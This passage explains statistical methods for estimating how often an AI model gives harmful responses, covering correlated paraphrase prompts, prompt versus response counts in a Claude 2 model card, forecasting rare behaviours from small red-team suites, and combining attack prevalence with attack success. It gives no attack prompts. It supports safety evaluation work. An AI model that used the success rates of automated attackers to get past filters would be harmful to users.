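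These figures are calculated as if prompts were independent, but benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases. If each family has m prompts and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For m = 10 and ρ = 0.1 the factor is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 1%.

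A developer also has to say whether it is counting prompts or responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that did so. But the model answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive responses, so the share of harmful responses is the rate that matters for deployment.

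In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each prompt in a small suite produces a harmful response, even when none has done so yet. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts, which lets them forecast risk for far more prompts than they test. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts produces a harmful response once in 10⁶ tries, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. In their model, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would produce a harmful response about once in 60 tries.

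When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. However, the method assumes that the suite and deployment have the same distribution. That assumption held by design in these experiments, because the same automated attacker wrote both sets of prompts. They suggest that data from a trial release could reduce the mismatch in practice, but not the part caused by changes over time.

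### Estimating how often harm occurs in use

To estimate harm across all use, the company needs to know how common attacks are as well as how often they succeed. If attacks make up a share a of messages and succeed at a rate s, and the assistant fails on ordinary messages at a rate f, then

harm rate = a × s + (1 − a) × f.

Suppose a red-team suite perfectly represents real attacks and shows that 5% of them cause harm. Suppose also that 0.01% of ordinary messages cause harm. If 0.1% of all messages are attacks, the overall harm rate is about 0.015%, and ordinary messages cause two-thirds of the harm. If 1% are attacks, the rate is about 0.06%, and attacks cause most of the harm. The red-team result is the same in both cases. The company can learn the share of attacks and the harm rate for ordinary messages only from its traffic, and to estimate the share of attacks, it has to recognise attacks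 that its filters may have missed.
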